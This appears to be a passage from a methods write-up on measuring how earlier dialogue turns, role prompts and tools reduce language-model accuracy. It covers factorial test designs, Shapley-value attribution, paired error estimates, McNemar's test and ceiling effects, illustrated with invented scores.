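These tests should use questions that no tool can answer, as BOULDER's do. A calculator or a tool that measures distances would improve the answers directly and hide any loss of accuracy caused by having tools.

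### Eight versions of one question

The earlier turns, the role prompt and the tools can each be present or absent, so a full factorial design has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of every question. The customer's question should have the same wording in all eight, and the train list should stay in the same place, for example in the system prompt. A ninth version with the list directly after the question would measure the effect of the list's position.

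Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets these scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 95 |
| Turns only | 85 |
| Role only | 93 |
| Tools only | 91 |
| Turns and role | 78 |
| Turns and tools | 72 |
| Role and tools | 87 |
| All three | 60 |

The full gap is 35 points. How much of it comes from the turns depends on when the tester adds them:

| Order in which the features are added | Loss from turns | Loss from role | Loss from tools |
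|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, role, tools | 10 | 7 | 18 |
| Turns, tools, role | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Role, turns, tools | 15 | 2 | 18 |
| Role, tools, turns | 27 | 2 | 6 |
| Tools, turns, role | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Tools, role, turns | 27 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 18 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

Every row adds up to 35 points. A researcher who added turns first could report that they lower accuracy by 10 points, and one who added them last could report a drop of 27.

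The last row solves this by averaging over all six orders. Economists know the result as the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among people who produced it together. The tester doesn't need to run anything in sequence, because the average is a weighted sum of the eight scores. For turns it is

$$\frac{s_0 - s_T}{3} + \frac{s_R - s_{TR}}{6} + \frac{s_S - s_{TS}}{6} + \frac{s_{RS} - s_{TRS}}{3}$$

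where *s* is the score and the letters show which features are present (*T* for turns, *R* for role, *S* for tool schemas and calls). With the numbers above, this gives 10/3 + 15/6 + 19/6 + 27/3 = 18.

Reporting interactions shows how the features combine, which the average hides. Turns alone lower accuracy by 10 points and tools alone by 4, but together they lower it by 23, which is 9 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between turns and role lowers accuracy by another 5 points, the one between role and tools by 2, and the one among all three by 3. In total, the separate effects account for 16 points of the loss and the interactions for 19.

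For a developer, the most useful figures are usually the accuracy gains from removing one feature at a time from the finished assistant. Here, removing the turns gains 27 points, removing the role prompt gains 12 and removing the tools gains 18. These gains add up to 57 points, which is more than the gap, so they can't be treated as shares of it.

BOULDER covers roughly five of the eight versions. It lacks tools alone, tools with turns, and tools with the travel assistant's instructions in a single turn. Kartáč and colleagues therefore measured the effect of tools only when turns and instructions were both present, and their data can't show whether tools would lower accuracy if either were missing.

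In the versions without tools, Qwen3 235B lost 22 points on the seven tasks other than walking routes when both earlier turns and the assistant's instructions were present. The turns account for 13 points if they are added first and 17 if they are added second, an average of about 15, which leaves about 7 for the instructions. Both figures are imprecise because the position of the data changed along with whichever feature was added first.

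### Right and wrong answers in pairs

The uncertainty of a paired gap depends on how many answers change. With *R* again the number that go from right to wrong in the dialogue, and *W* the number that go from wrong to right, the standard error over *n* questions is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{R + W - \frac{(R-W)^2}{n}}$$

and the 95 per cent interval is about two standard errors on either side.

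Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when each is asked alone and 60 in the dialogue. If it lost 12 correct answers and gained 2, the gap is 10 points, with an interval from about 3 to 17. If it lost 28 and gained 18, the gap is the same, but the interval runs from about −3 to 23. Because the two averages are the same in both cases, a study should publish *R* and *W* as well.

McNemar's test is another way to answer the same question. If the dialogue made no difference, a changed answer would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 28 to 18 about 18 per cent of the time. Liu used this test on 1,000 questions per condition, while Kartáč and colleagues used t-tests.

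A study with eight models, eight tasks and one comparison for each model-task pair has 64 significance tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three would look significant even if the dialogue had no effect. A single result in a large table therefore deserves less trust than a pattern across models.

Measuring an interaction takes even more questions, because it compares two differences and so involves four scores, each with its own error. With scores around 80 per cent and no benefit from pairing, 100 questions would give an interval of about ±16 points, and the 9-point interaction in the invented example would be too small to distinguish from zero. About 1,000 questions would narrow the interval to ±5, and pairing should narrow it further. BOULDER's program can generate that many questions, so the main cost would be running the models.

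The simplest way to compute the average over orders is to apply the weighted sum to each question separately, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The mean of these values is the share, and their spread gives its standard error. This method uses the pairing automatically because it keeps all eight answers to a question together.

Repeating each question would also show which changes are ordinary variation. Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question alone and 20 with irrelevant text before it. They then drew both sets from the answers to the question alone to estimate how large the changes would look if the text had no effect, and subtracted that estimate from the changes they measured.

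The remaining changes on individual questions were often much larger than the average change. On graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall, but its accuracy on the typical question rose or fell by 11.3 points. On the worst-hit tenth of the questions, its accuracy fell by 53.2 points.

They also found almost no relation between the questions that changed in one model and those that changed in another. This is another reason to check whether the models in Tack and colleagues' maths test failed on the same problems, since ordinary instability would not produce that overlap.

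### Scores near the ceiling

A baseline close to 100 per cent leaves room for a large loss but hides small improvements and may also hide small losses. If a model can solve a question easily, a role prompt might make it slightly less reliable without causing any wrong answers. Adding turns as well could then cause errors, and the results would show an interaction between the role prompt and the added turns even if each had reduced reliability by the same small amount.

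Liu's measurements show a threshold of this sort. Qwen2.5 1.5B kept finding the secret code until the share of its attention on the right sentence fell to about 0.35, and then it failed abruptly. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this is a correlation, but it shows how two mild disturbances that look harmless separately could look serious when combined.

Very low scores cause the opposite problem. GPT-4.1 seemed stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it got only 3.8 per cent right to begin with, so its score could hardly fall. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading such a result as robustness.

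Choosing questions with a range of difficulty can keep the baseline below the maximum. BOULDER's distance questions are too easy on their own, since seven models scored 1.00 and the other 0.98. Asking for the total length of a route with several stops would lower the baseline without changing the subject. A model with a true success rate of 96 per cent can occasionally answer 100 out of 100 questions correctly, so even a perfect baseline is uncertain by a few points.

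Researchers can also report results in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A fall from 98 to 94 per cent triples the number of wrong answers and is much larger in log-odds than a fall from 62 to 58. An interaction that appears in percentage points but vanishes in log-odds may come from the 100 per cent ceiling on accuracy. Developers will still want the percentage points, which show how many more customers get a wrong answer.
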